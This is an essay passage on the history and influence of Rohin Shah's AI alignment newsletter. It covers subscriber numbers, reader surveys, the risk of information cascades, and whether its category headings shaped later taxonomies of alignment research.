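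Shah later gave some agent foundations work much more space. The whole of #127 was about Cartesian frames, and #163 opened with finite factored sets, a mathematical approach to cause and time. Both were by Scott Garrabrant, who had led MIRI's program. The increase in agent foundations summaries in the newsletter's later years may partly reflect Shah finding more work he could explain, rather than growth in the field.

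In 2019, a reader asked for an occasional overview of the most important papers. Shah suggested choosing the most interesting papers from someone else's annual review of the alignment literature, then looking up his summaries of them in the database. He said this would give the reader a second view of what mattered, and that the review might include an agent foundations paper he had not summarised.

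## Did the headings shape how readers understood the field?

The newsletter had many readers for such a small field, and it influenced how at least some of them saw alignment research. There is hardly any evidence that its headings had this effect, since people can learn a lot from the summaries without noticing how the writer sorted them.

### How many people read it

In April 2019, a year after launch, the newsletter had 889 subscribers. This puzzled Shah, who thought technical and policy researchers in AI safety would account for only 100 to 200 of them even if most had signed up.

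To find out who the others were, Shah looked up 25 subscribers at random. He had met eight and heard of two more. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), and two were AI researchers sympathetic to that concern. Three were students, three were other people interested in AI and existential risk, and two were involved with AI startups. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in the subject, and he couldn't easily find the remaining five. If four in 25 was typical, about 140 subscribers came from the existential risk community, which is close to his estimate for researchers. With such a small sample, though, the true figure could easily have been anywhere from 40 to 320.

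One reader suggested that many subscribers were hoping to enter the field. He estimated that the effective altruism movement had about 10,000 people. In a survey of the movement, about 16% called AI risk a top priority, and he guessed that half of those were considering a career in it. That gives 800 people, or 1,000 with his rounding. Shah found this roughly plausible, although from his own experience he would have guessed that only 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field.

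By April 2021 the number of subscribers had nearly tripled, without any publicity. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | Just over 50% | About 39% |
| Opens per issue | About 450 | About 950 |
| Click rate | 10–15% | About 4% |
| Clicks per issue | About 90–130 | About 100 |

About twice as many people opened each issue, but no more of them went on to the original papers. Shah suggested that readers had less need to because his summaries now explained more, and that an issue with fewer articles was less likely to include one that interested them. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the newsletter, it had over 2,600 subscribers by December 2021.

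These figures are only a rough guide to readership. They leave out people who read the newsletter on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or Twitter, and they count people who opened an email and closed it again. Early in the pandemic the open rate kept switching between under 20% and over 40%, and Shah had no idea why.

### What readers got from it

Shah surveyed his readers in spring 2021 and got 66 responses, including at least one duplicate, from under 3% of subscribers. Judging by the names, people working in the field were much more likely to respond than other readers, and people who liked the newsletter probably were too.

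Readers rated the newsletter on a five-point scale from "Useless" to "This is amazing!" The average was 4.47 for the newsletter overall, 4.27 for regular summaries, 4.02 for highlights, 3.95 for opinions, 3.91 for the newsletter as a source of interesting things to read, and 3.88 for the long summaries that filled a whole issue. Shah attributed the high overall score to different readers valuing different parts, since one or two good parts were enough to make someone subscribe. The ratings he reported did not cover the headings.

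When he asked readers what value they got from the newsletter, by far the most common answer was that it helped them keep up with the field, especially work that wasn't on the Alignment Forum. Readers had made similar comments in 2019. One said he would not know how to find all the new papers and posts without the newsletter. A college student was gradually learning the subject by looking up whatever they did not understand in the summaries.

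Another reader, a relative layperson, used the newsletter to keep the "shape of the field" in mind in case they ever needed to engage with it more deeply. None of these readers came closer to describing the newsletter as a map. But this reader attributed its usefulness to the differences between the papers' viewpoints and the newsletter's, and did not mention the categories.

It is harder to tell whether the newsletter changed what people believed. Not counting one colleague at CHAI, someone commented on its content only about once every three or four weeks. Shah thought this was most likely because he told readers things they had not known but agreed with once they heard them. He worried that people who agree so readily may not be learning much. Two years later he was just as unsure about the newsletter's impact.

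In the clearest example of the newsletter's influence, Shah's choice of articles affected how a researcher at a computational cognitive science lab saw the field. The researcher gave a talk arguing that alignment research drew on too narrow a range of philosophy, and based this description of the field partly on work highlighted in the newsletter. Shah replied that the highlights were a fair way to see what the alignment community thought about, but that they would make it look more parochial than it was, because they depended on what he considered important and what he understood. He added that someone who went by what Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, thought important would get a very different picture. The researcher agreed.

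### The risk of information cascades

Shah considered only one possible harm from the newsletter important enough to discuss in 2019. This was an information cascade, in which a belief spreads because each person takes other people's belief as evidence for it. Suppose ten researchers accept a claim because they all read it in the same issue. Each may then count the other nine as independent opinions, even though they all got the claim from the same source. Shah thought nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so a mistake of his could have spread widely.

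Rohin Shah, who ran the newsletter, wasn't too worried that it would cause information cascades, in which people adopt an idea because others believe it. The newsletter covered so much that some readers were bound to forget any particular idea, so he thought only "big" ideas that he often repeated could cause a cascade. His main example was his general opposition to the approach to AI safety associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that approach still seemed common among researchers. He would also have been very surprised if established researchers had adopted a big idea solely because others believed it, though they might have given those beliefs too much weight.

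The example is only mildly reassuring. An approach can lose many supporters and still be common, and Shah had no count from before the newsletter began.

One reader gave two other reasons for thinking the risk was low: the newsletter made clear which opinions were Shah's and which were the authors', and people in this field were unusually alert to cascades. Shah accepted the second reason but not the first. He said that journalists' views are also plainly their own, yet people still agree with them uncritically. He worried mostly that researchers would too readily accept what he said about areas outside their own. The reader suggested publishing two or more people's opinions of the same paper, which would have shown readers that informed people disagreed.

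The risk of cascades was also one of Shah's reasons for keeping strong criticism out of the public version. He thought the newsletter probably shaped the views of a significant fraction of people thinking about AI safety, so he wanted to give space to views he disagreed with and summarise them as well as he could, because any attack he made would inevitably be on a weaker version of them.

Shah knew that keeping disagreement out of the newsletter had drawbacks. Disagreement is one of the main ways a field makes progress, since it exposes confusion and lets people combine what they know. He thought researchers could disagree elsewhere, and he raised his own stronger objections on the Alignment Forum, in private messages and in conversation. He also expected a newsletter without disputes to attract fewer readers.

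The policy was meant to stop Shah's mistakes from spreading, but it may also have made readers less likely to point them out. One regular reader approved of it but said that the lack of strong negative opinions made him feel less need to correct anything.

### Could headings spread more easily than ideas?

Shah used the heading "Learning human intent" for more than three years, so a regular reader could have remembered the phrase even after forgetting every paper under it. Shah's main reason for not worrying was that readers would forget any single idea among so many, and that reason does not apply well to headings.

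A heading can implicitly suggest that some kinds of work belong together or that others don't count. The heading "Near-term concerns", for example, could have given a newcomer the impression that adversarial examples were not part of alignment. Rohin Shah labelled his opinions as opinions but did not mark the headings as his own judgments, so readers had less reason to question them.

His point about established researchers is also less reassuring when applied to newcomers, who didn't yet have their own categories. Shah thought one of the newsletter's main benefits was helping them learn without a mentor.

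However, many readers could have avoided the headings almost entirely. Someone searching the database for a title did not need the categories. In 2021 Shah advised busy people to read only the highlights, which he had by then stopped repeating under their subject headings. The headings also varied from issue to issue, which made them harder to learn.

If they did shape how people divided up the field, other researchers should have started using them. Shah himself often didn't.

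### Shah's own maps of the field

In January 2020, Shah published a review of alignment work from 2018 and 2019. He chose from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300. The newsletter had already summarised most of these, so he was arranging much the same material for a different purpose. A few months later, he arranged it again in a talk based on the review, *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, this time as a list of problems with possible solutions to each.

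| Subject | Newsletter | Review | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what people want | Learning human intent | Value learning | Value learning, which includes learning human intent |
| Iterated amplification | Its own heading in 2018 | Scaling to superhuman abilities | A way for value learning to exceed human performance |
| Adversarial examples | Near-term concerns in April 2018 | Robustness | Not placed |
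| Inner alignment | No known heading | Agency and optimization | A main problem |
| Interpretability | Its own heading | Its own heading | An aid to several solutions |
| Limiting an AI's side effects | Probably "Preventing bad behavior" | Impact regularization | Preventing catastrophes |

Adversarial examples appeared in a different place each time. In the talk, Shah said they seemed relevant to alignment but that he could not see where they fitted.

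In the review, Shah grouped iterated amplification with debate, a method in which an AI argues against a copy of itself and a person judges who won. Both methods are meant to reach the answer that a huge tree of people would reach if each worked on a small part of the question. Iterated amplification trains the AI on individual steps in the tree, whereas a debate follows one path down it, to the point the two sides most dispute. He thought either both methods would work or neither would. A heading for iterated amplification alone does not show readers this connection.

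The talk also gave inner alignment a prominent place, though the newsletter had no known heading for it. Shah's example was an AI that learns to win at noughts and crosses and then has to play Connect Four. It may play skilfully towards the wrong goal, trying to get three in a row instead of four. Training would not have revealed the problem, because three in a row is what its developers wanted in noughts and crosses.

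Interpretability posed the opposite problem because it fit too many categories. It could help people find situations in which an AI would misbehave, give the AI better feedback, and check how it had reached an answer. The newsletter gave each item only one category, so its headings could not show all these uses.

He didn't regard the review's headings as definitive either. He wrote that AI safety work "is hard to cluster" and that its real structure was a graph linking related articles. He ordered the topics to bring out the links he found most salient, and advised readers with enough time not to pay much attention to the hierarchy. A boxed AI called BoMAI didn't fit in any section.

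The review also left out the names of authors and organisations. Shah suggested that readers take the chance to judge arguments by their content rather than by their trust in the author. That would make a cascade less likely, but a heading associated with one researcher's proposal reminds readers whose idea it is.

In the talk, Shah also wondered whether "specification learning" would be a better name for value learning, since a robot that learns to clean your room is not learning values in any moral sense. He kept "value learning" because that name had stuck. The newsletter had used the heading "Learning human intent" for two years, but it had evidently not replaced the term.

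### Who reused the categories?

The clearest example of reuse is the Future of Life Institute's podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020), on which Shah was a guest. Its listed topics include robustness, scaling to superhuman abilities, universality and impact regularization, which are headings in the review and appear there in the same order. Because Shah took part, this is weak evidence that anyone else had adopted his scheme.

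Several later overviews link to the review, but a link does not show that their writers borrowed its categories. One of them, *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* (2020), is by someone who had read about alignment for years and still wanted a map that gave practical guidance. Its author complained that research agendas listed problems without saying much about why they were critically important, which new headings alone would not have fixed.

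In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) included 420 of the newsletter's summaries in a large public collection, the Alignment Research Dataset. They cited the newsletter among earlier attempts to catalogue and classify the field, but did not divide the field by its headings.

The researchers used articles from the Alignment Forum and the preprint server arXiv. A language model converted each article's title and abstract (or opening paragraphs) into 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar articles. An algorithm then sorted the articles into five groups. The researchers looked at who wrote most in each group to name it, then checked the names against the most common words.

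| Group | Articles | Nearest newsletter headings |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Learning human intent; reinforcement learning |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Agent foundations |
| Tool alignment, mostly language models | 593 | None |
| AI governance | 383 | AI strategy and policy |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning human intent; problems |

The last column is a rough match by subject. The similarities do not show that Kirchner and colleagues copied anything. They called the second group "agent foundations" in an appendix, but they could have taken that name from MIRI. The differences are more informative. Alignment foundations was the largest group, with 31% of the articles, though Shah often skipped such work. Another group was mostly about language models, which had no heading of their own among the newsletter's known headings.

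The researchers partly chose the number of groups, so five is not the true number of subfields. In June 2022, when the newsletter was four years old and close to its end, Kirchner and colleagues wrote that no division of alignment research into subfields was universally accepted. If the newsletter's headings had become the standard way to divide the field, they should have noticed while cataloguing it.

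They used the newsletter to find papers, then trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers cited in them. Shah's choice of papers therefore had some influence on which papers the classifier labeled as alignment research, but his headings had no visible role.

The website *AI Safety Papers*, which Ozzie Gooen mostly built for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, also reused the summaries. It let people search a database that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel had announced in December 2020. Users could click on a tag to find related papers, but one user couldn't find a list of the tags. Gooen did not say that the tags came from the newsletter.

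Shah asked for each summary to link to its original issue, so that people could read the opinion and the surrounding entries. Some summaries referred to "the previous summary", which made no sense on a separate page. He also told readers that they might prefer the site to his spreadsheet for searching old issues. Anyone who used the site this way would have read the summaries outside his original arrangement.

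### Maps from 2025

A researcher at CHAI, where the newsletter began, published *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025). Its category "Value learning & specification" covers teaching models the right objectives, including by training them on human feedback or inferring goals from behaviour. This overlaps heavily with the newsletter's "Learning human intent". Another category, "Scalable oversight", covers cases where people can't practically judge an AI's work directly. Iterated amplification would fit there because it was meant to solve that problem.

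These two categories don't show where the researcher got them. People who study the same methods may group them similarly without having read the same newsletter. The researcher called the taxonomy a rough attempt, probably biased towards familiar areas. A commenter replied that their own team had made a similar taxonomy the year before.

A much larger review from 2025, the third in an annual series, classified each research agenda in several ways, whereas the newsletter gave each item one category. The review sorted agendas into groups and labelled each one with the alignment problems it might help to solve, its general approach and how optimistic it seemed. The last two labels came from a three-by-three grid by Richard Ngo, who had been the newsletter's second writer, but the newsletter's headings never sorted research by approach and optimism.
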